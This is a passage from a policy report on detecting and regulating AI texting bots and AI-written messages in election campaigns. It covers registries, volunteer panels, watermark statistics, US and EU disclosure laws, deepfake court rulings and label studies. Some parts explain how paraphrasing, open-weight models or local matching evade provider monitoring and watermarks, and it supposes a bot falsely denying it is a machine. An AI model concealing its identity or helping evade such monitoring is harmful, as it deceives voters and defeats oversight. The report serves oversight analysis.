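Campaign spending reports are most revealing when a vendor sells only one product. A payment to Convos, which sells only an AI texting bot, is good evidence of AI texting, unlike a payment to OpenAI or a consultant. But a payment to Convos doesn't show which company's model the bot uses.

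The reports can come too late to matter. A congressional candidate's spending in the last 19 days before a general election normally first appears in a report due 30 days after the election. But outside groups must report larger sums spent for or against a federal candidate within a day or two.

Meta and Google publish archives of the political advertisements they carry in the United States, with each advertisement's wording, sponsor, cost range and rough audience breakdown. A researcher might find 500 versions of one advertisement, some reaching mainly young men and others mainly older women. That would be good evidence of microtargeting, but a human copywriter could have written the versions. The archives also leave out emails and text messages, which are cheaper to send and easier to tailor.

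### Registration of text senders

US phone carriers require organisations that use software to send texts from ordinary ten-digit numbers to register first, and can block those that don't. The sender or its vendor submits the sender's legal name, tax number, reason for texting and some sample messages to an industry database called The Campaign Registry. "Campaign" here means any series of texts, including a shop's. Candidates and political committees generally also have to prove who they are, often through a non-profit called Campaign Verify.

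The registry can therefore link an anonymous-looking number to an organisation, though the public can't search it. It is much less useful for detecting AI use, because the standard form has no question about whether a person or a model writes the messages. The samples are little help either, since a person usually writes the opening message even in AI texting.

Carriers could add a question about automated replies and check some answers by texting the senders' numbers. A sender that lied would risk losing its phone numbers, which are harder to replace in the last week of a campaign than a ChatGPT account. The question would also cover campaigns that run open-weight models. But carriers built the system to limit spam and fraud, and have little reason of their own to care whether software writes the replies.

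### Messages collected from recipients

Researchers can collect campaign emails by joining mailing lists. Texts are harder to collect because campaigns choose whom to send them to, so researchers would need a panel of volunteers who forward what they receive.

A small panel could detect a large operation. The Wisconsin group reportedly texted 1.17 million people, about a quarter of the state's adults, so a random panel of 100 adults would have included about 25 recipients. If the group had sent 500 different versions at random, those 25 people would have received about 24 of the versions. But if a campaign texted only 5,000 people in the state, the panel would have just a one-in-ten chance of including any of them.

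Different wording suggests that a campaign is testing or tailoring its messages, but it doesn't prove that a model wrote them. A conversation is better evidence. At the reply rates in Wisconsin, probably none of 25 recipients would reply unprompted, so panel members would have to do so deliberately. They could then time the answers and ask whether they were texting a machine. Few volunteer teams could reply as fast as a bot at three in the morning. A vendor can slow its bot down, but if the bot falsely denies being a machine, the recipient has the denial in writing.

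Collecting messages this way also intrudes less on privacy than a provider's monitoring does, because the volunteers agree to hand over their own conversations.

### Watermarks and text detectors

An investigator needs evidence in the text itself to connect a message to a particular provider. OpenAI now puts an invisible watermark in the images its tools generate and attaches metadata about their origin. It is also previewing a public website that checks images for both. It has announced nothing similar for text, though in 2024 it said it had developed a text watermark and was still considering whether to use it. Google does watermark text from its Gemini app.

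A text watermark is a pattern in the choice of words. A model usually has several plausible options for each next word. In a simple watermark, the software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two halves, differently at each step, and makes the model slightly more likely to choose words from one half. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count how many words came from the favoured halves.

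Suppose ordinary writing takes 50 percent of its words from the favoured halves and watermarked writing takes 65 percent. For a text of *n* words, the watermarked count exceeds the ordinary one by an average of 0.15*n* words. The standard deviation of the ordinary count is √(0.25*n*), so the gap in standard deviations is

0.15*n* / √(0.25*n*) = 0.3√*n*

This comes to 6 for a 400-word email but only 2.1 for a 50-word text message. A cautious detector might flag only values above 4, which ordinary writing would exceed about three times in 100,000. It would catch 98 percent of the emails and about 2 percent of the text messages. An investigator could make up for the shortness of the texts by pooling eight separately written ones from the same sender, which together are as long as the email.

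Paraphrasing or translating the text can remove the watermark, and a campaign that runs an open-weight model can leave it out. A watermark also can't show how someone used the text, since a volunteer's letter to her neighbour and a campaign's mass mailing would carry the same mark. But if a panel showed that thousands of people had received a message with OpenAI's watermark, the company would have evidence that its model wrote the message and that it was sent at scale. Neither the company's logs nor the recipients' phones alone provide evidence of both.

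Detectors that work without a watermark look for statistical patterns typical of AI writing. OpenAI withdrew its detector in 2023 because of low accuracy. In the company's tests, it recognised 26 percent of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human-written ones, and OpenAI warned that it was very unreliable below 1,000 characters. Later detectors do better on long passages, but text messages are often shorter than 200 characters, and consultants' own writing can be as formulaic as a model's.

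A provider could instead let people submit a suspicious message and search its stored answers for a match. This would work on short texts if the wording was distinctive. It would fail if the customer had a zero-retention contract or had rewritten the answer. The provider would also have to avoid revealing who had asked for the text.

### Laws that require bots to identify themselves

Disclosure laws could spare outsiders this investigation by requiring campaigns to tell voters when they are talking to a machine. According to NPR, campaigns in California and North Dakota already have to tell people in the first message if they are texting a virtual assistant, but the wording of the two laws is narrower than NPR's description.

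California's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, a 2019 law published by Public.Law, makes it illegal to use a bot online to influence a vote "with the intent to mislead the other person about its artificial identity" in order to deceive that person about the content. Disclosing the bot removes the liability. A prosecutor would have to prove intent to deceive someone about both the bot's identity and what it said. A bot that called itself Emma from the campaign office but described the candidate's record accurately might be legal.

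California's bot law may not cover ordinary text messages. It defines a bot as an automated "online account", as Akin Gump's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019) explains, and "online" means on a public-facing website or application. A bill analysed in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025) would have gone much further, requiring every bot to disclose itself before any interaction and to answer truthfully when people asked what it was. A committee held back the bill in August 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025).

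The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1167* (2025) requires a disclaimer on political content that uses AI to "visually or audibly impersonate a human". It exempts content that uses AI solely to generate text, so it would cover a phone bot with a human-sounding voice, but apparently not one that only sends texts. The bill passed both chambers with no votes against and took effect on 1 August 2025.

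New Jersey's proposed Bill A4729 fits AI texting much better. It covers chatbots that give voters election information or describe a candidate's accomplishments, policies or qualifications, according to National Law Review's *Proposed New Jersey Legislation Signals Expanding AI Compliance Obligations* (2026). The disclosure must come before the content, and the bill doesn't require proof of intent to deceive. Fines are $6,000 for a first offence and $12,000 for each later offence. A single $6,000 fine would have added 7 percent to the reported cost of the Wisconsin operation, but if every undisclosed conversation counted as a separate offence, the fines for 10,000 conversations would total about $120 million. According to LegiList's *A 4729* (2026), the bill had reached the Assembly's appropriations committee by May 2026.

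None of these measures would require a label on an email that a model wrote and a person sent.

### Deepfake laws in court

States have legislated far more about fake pictures, voices and videos than about text. By June 2026, more than 30 had passed laws on AI-generated media in political advertising, most commonly requiring a disclaimer, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). OpenAI supports a Senate bill that would prohibit knowingly distributing deceptive AI content about federal candidates but would not restrict truthful mass messaging.

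Courts have rejected several of the state laws. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked a California law against deceptive election media (Los Angeles Times, *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads*, 2024). The ruling didn't affect a separate California law that requires candidates and political committees to disclose AI in their advertisements. In August 2025 the same court struck down a California law that would have required social media platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates (Bloomberg Government, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*, 2025).

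In January 2026 a federal judge struck down Hawaii's law, even though advertisers could comply by adding a disclaimer. The law banned the reckless distribution of deceptive AI media that risked harming a candidate's prospects or changing how people voted. The judge ruled that the state had not shown why less restrictive measures, such as answering false claims and teaching voters to recognise deepfakes, would be inadequate. The judge also found the law too vague, because it punished a "risk" of harm that officials could assess according to their own political views. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) quotes the ruling at length.

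An expert for the plaintiffs in that case argued that written misinformation is also convincing and spreads quickly. A state that wanted to require labels on all AI-written campaign text would have to explain why the same words need a label only when a machine writes them. A requirement to identify chatbots is easier to defend because it corrects a specific false belief about who is replying, but the deepfake rulings don't settle whether courts would uphold it.

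Minnesota can keep enforcing its political deepfake ban for now because an appeals court found that a legislator who challenged it had waited too long to ask for an emergency order, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). The court didn't decide whether the ban was constitutional. In September 2026, a federal judge found Montana's disclaimer law likely unconstitutional but blocked enforcement only against the former legislator and the political committee that had sued, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026).

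The Montana dispute began with complaints about digitally altered mailers. The state's regulator later concluded that the mailers were satire and said he would dismiss all three complaints, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client's AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026), a statement from the plaintiffs' lawyers. People could complain because the alterations were visible, but a voter who receives a well-written paragraph can't tell from reading it whether a language model wrote it.

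### AI voices in phone calls

Federal rules cover AI phone callers such as Ashley. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that existing restrictions on calls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" include voices generated by AI. Such calls remain legal under the same conditions as recorded calls, as *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024) points out, although headlines said the ruling made them illegal. The restrictions apply even if a person is on the line to operate the voice, according to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024).

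Cooley's *FCC* (2024) doubts that the ruling would stop fake voices in political campaigns, because the underlying law exempts some noncommercial calls. That exemption mainly helps campaigns that call landlines, since a campaign generally needs the recipient's prior consent to use an artificial voice in calls to mobile phones. The consent requirement may be one reason AI phone calls have remained rarer than AI texts, which a ruling about voices doesn't cover.

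### The European Union's rules

The EU's regulation on political advertising has applied since October 2025. Political advertisements must carry a label and a notice that states who paid, how much and for which election. If a campaign uses personal data to target an online advertisement, it needs the person's explicit consent and must explain its main targeting criteria, including whether an AI system helped with targeting or delivery. The regulation doesn't require the campaign to say that AI wrote the advertisement. Meta and Google stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU rather than comply, so researchers can find fewer of them in the companies' archives.

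The EU's AI Act classifies a system as high-risk if its purpose is to influence an election or how people vote. The category excludes tools whose output voters never see directly, such as software for organising a campaign. OpenAI makes a similar distinction between internal work and messages to voters. Companies that build high-risk systems must document them, keep logs, allow for human oversight and register them in a public EU database. A vendor of persuasive texting bots would therefore have an entry in that database, and the United States has no comparable public record.

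The EU has postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. They also depend on a system's intended purpose, so a general assistant such as ChatGPT doesn't become high-risk because one staff member uses it to write a fundraising email. But a company that turns a general model into a campaign bot can become subject to the duties. A separate rule, in force since August 2026, requires chatbots to tell people they are dealing with AI unless this is obvious. Unlike California's law, this rule applies regardless of intent.

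### Whether a label weakens the message

Telling readers that AI wrote a message seems to make little difference to how persuasive it is. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies. They told some participants that an AI had written the text, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved opinions by an average of 9.74 percentage points, and the labels made no significant difference, although about 95 percent of those who saw one believed it. Chen and colleagues found the same for chatbots that identified themselves as AI.

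Telling people that a chatbot is against their party has a larger effect. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), DiGiuseppe and Robison had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about a mistaken belief they held on economic policy. Participants who were briefly warned that the model was biased against their party were persuaded 28 percent less and argued back more.

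A label that names the sponsor might therefore protect voters better than one that discloses only the use of AI. Even so, most of the persuasive effect remained despite the warning. Velez and colleagues argue that open persuasion is easier to regulate than hidden persuasion and more likely to provoke a backlash from users. If voters stop replying when they learn that they are texting a bot, that backlash could hurt a campaign more than any loss of persuasive effect.

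Labels may also create undeserved mistrust. A study by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants found that an AI disclaimer made viewers more sceptical of an advertisement even when it contained no AI content, according to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*. Consultants have an interest in fewer disclaimers, and mistrust may not reduce an advertisement's effect on votes. But the finding suggests why a campaign might make its label hard to notice. Reuters (2026) described a Republican advertisement that showed a fabricated video of James Talarico, with the words "AI-generated" in easily missed type in a corner.

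### Matching banned uses to evidence

The table covers the main uses that OpenAI bans, for a campaign that uses OpenAI's own service and doesn't publicise what it is doing.

| Banned use | Best signal for the provider | Best outside record | What could be exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk email, written in one request | None | A recipient's copy | Nothing: the email is visible, but not the model's role |
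| Bulk emails, in hundreds of generated versions | Many near-identical requests | Copies from many recipients | The provider could detect it, and outsiders could suspect it |
| Individual targeting, with voter data in the prompts | Voter-file fields | Different messages to different panel members | The provider could detect it, and outsiders could see the tailoring |
| Individual targeting, with voters matched to messages on the campaign's own computer | None, if it requests only a few versions | Panel messages or advertising archives | Nothing: the targeting may be visible, but not the model's role |
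| Public chatbot | A system prompt that names the candidate | The chatbot itself | Both could find it, but outsiders might not know whose model it uses |
| Automated texting | A system prompt and a stream of short replies | Recipients' conversations and payments to an AI texting vendor | Both could find it, but outsiders might not know whose model it uses |
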